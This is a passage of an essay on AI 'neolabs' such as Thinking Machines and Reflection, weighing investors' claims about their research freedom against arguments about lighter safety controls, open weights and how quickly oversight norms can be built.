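Investors argue that neolabs can do research that the large labs no longer make room for. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova writes that they have the freedom and money to pursue ideas that established companies aren't exploring. Alexander Joel-Carbonell of the investment firm HV Capital makes a similar case in the in.gr report, blaming the growing pressure on the large labs to produce commercial results.

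Release dates don't show an obvious speed advantage for neolabs. Thinking Machines took 17 months to release its first model and Reflection took about 31, while Anthropic had trained its first Claude by the spring of 2022, little more than a year after its founders left OpenAI. Neolabs could still plausibly move faster because they carry fewer safety demands. A researcher at a large lab may have to wait for a review before starting a risky experiment, while one at a company of 40 people can begin the same afternoon. But these investors' case is about commercial pressure, and Radical considers guaranteed access to computing power the real constraint on neolabs. A company waiting for chips gains little by skipping a review.

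A better defence of lighter controls is that less capable models need fewer of them. Thinking Machines says that Inkling and Inkling-Small are not the most capable models available, and it expects its approach to change as its models improve. FutureSearch reports that Inkling ranked thirteenth of roughly a hundred models on one index at release. Beam scored 30 on a later version of the index, where fifth place required 54. Protecting such models as strictly as the strongest ones at OpenAI or Anthropic would make little sense.

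The defence works less well for open weights. When someone finds a new way to misuse a model, the company can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, as it could if it only sold access. The defence is also weaker for companies that automate AI research. Such a company may have a mediocre model or none, but its system could still speed up the development of more capable models by running experiments with another company's model, and a test of its own model wouldn't detect that.

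A company also can't build an oversight norm as quickly as it can improve a model. FutureSearch's central estimates are that Safe Superintelligence, Reflection and Thinking Machines will reach the frontier in 2031 or early 2032, but its range for Safe Superintelligence begins in November 2027. If a company waits until it reaches the frontier to practise stopping a release, it may have few people left who have seen one stopped.
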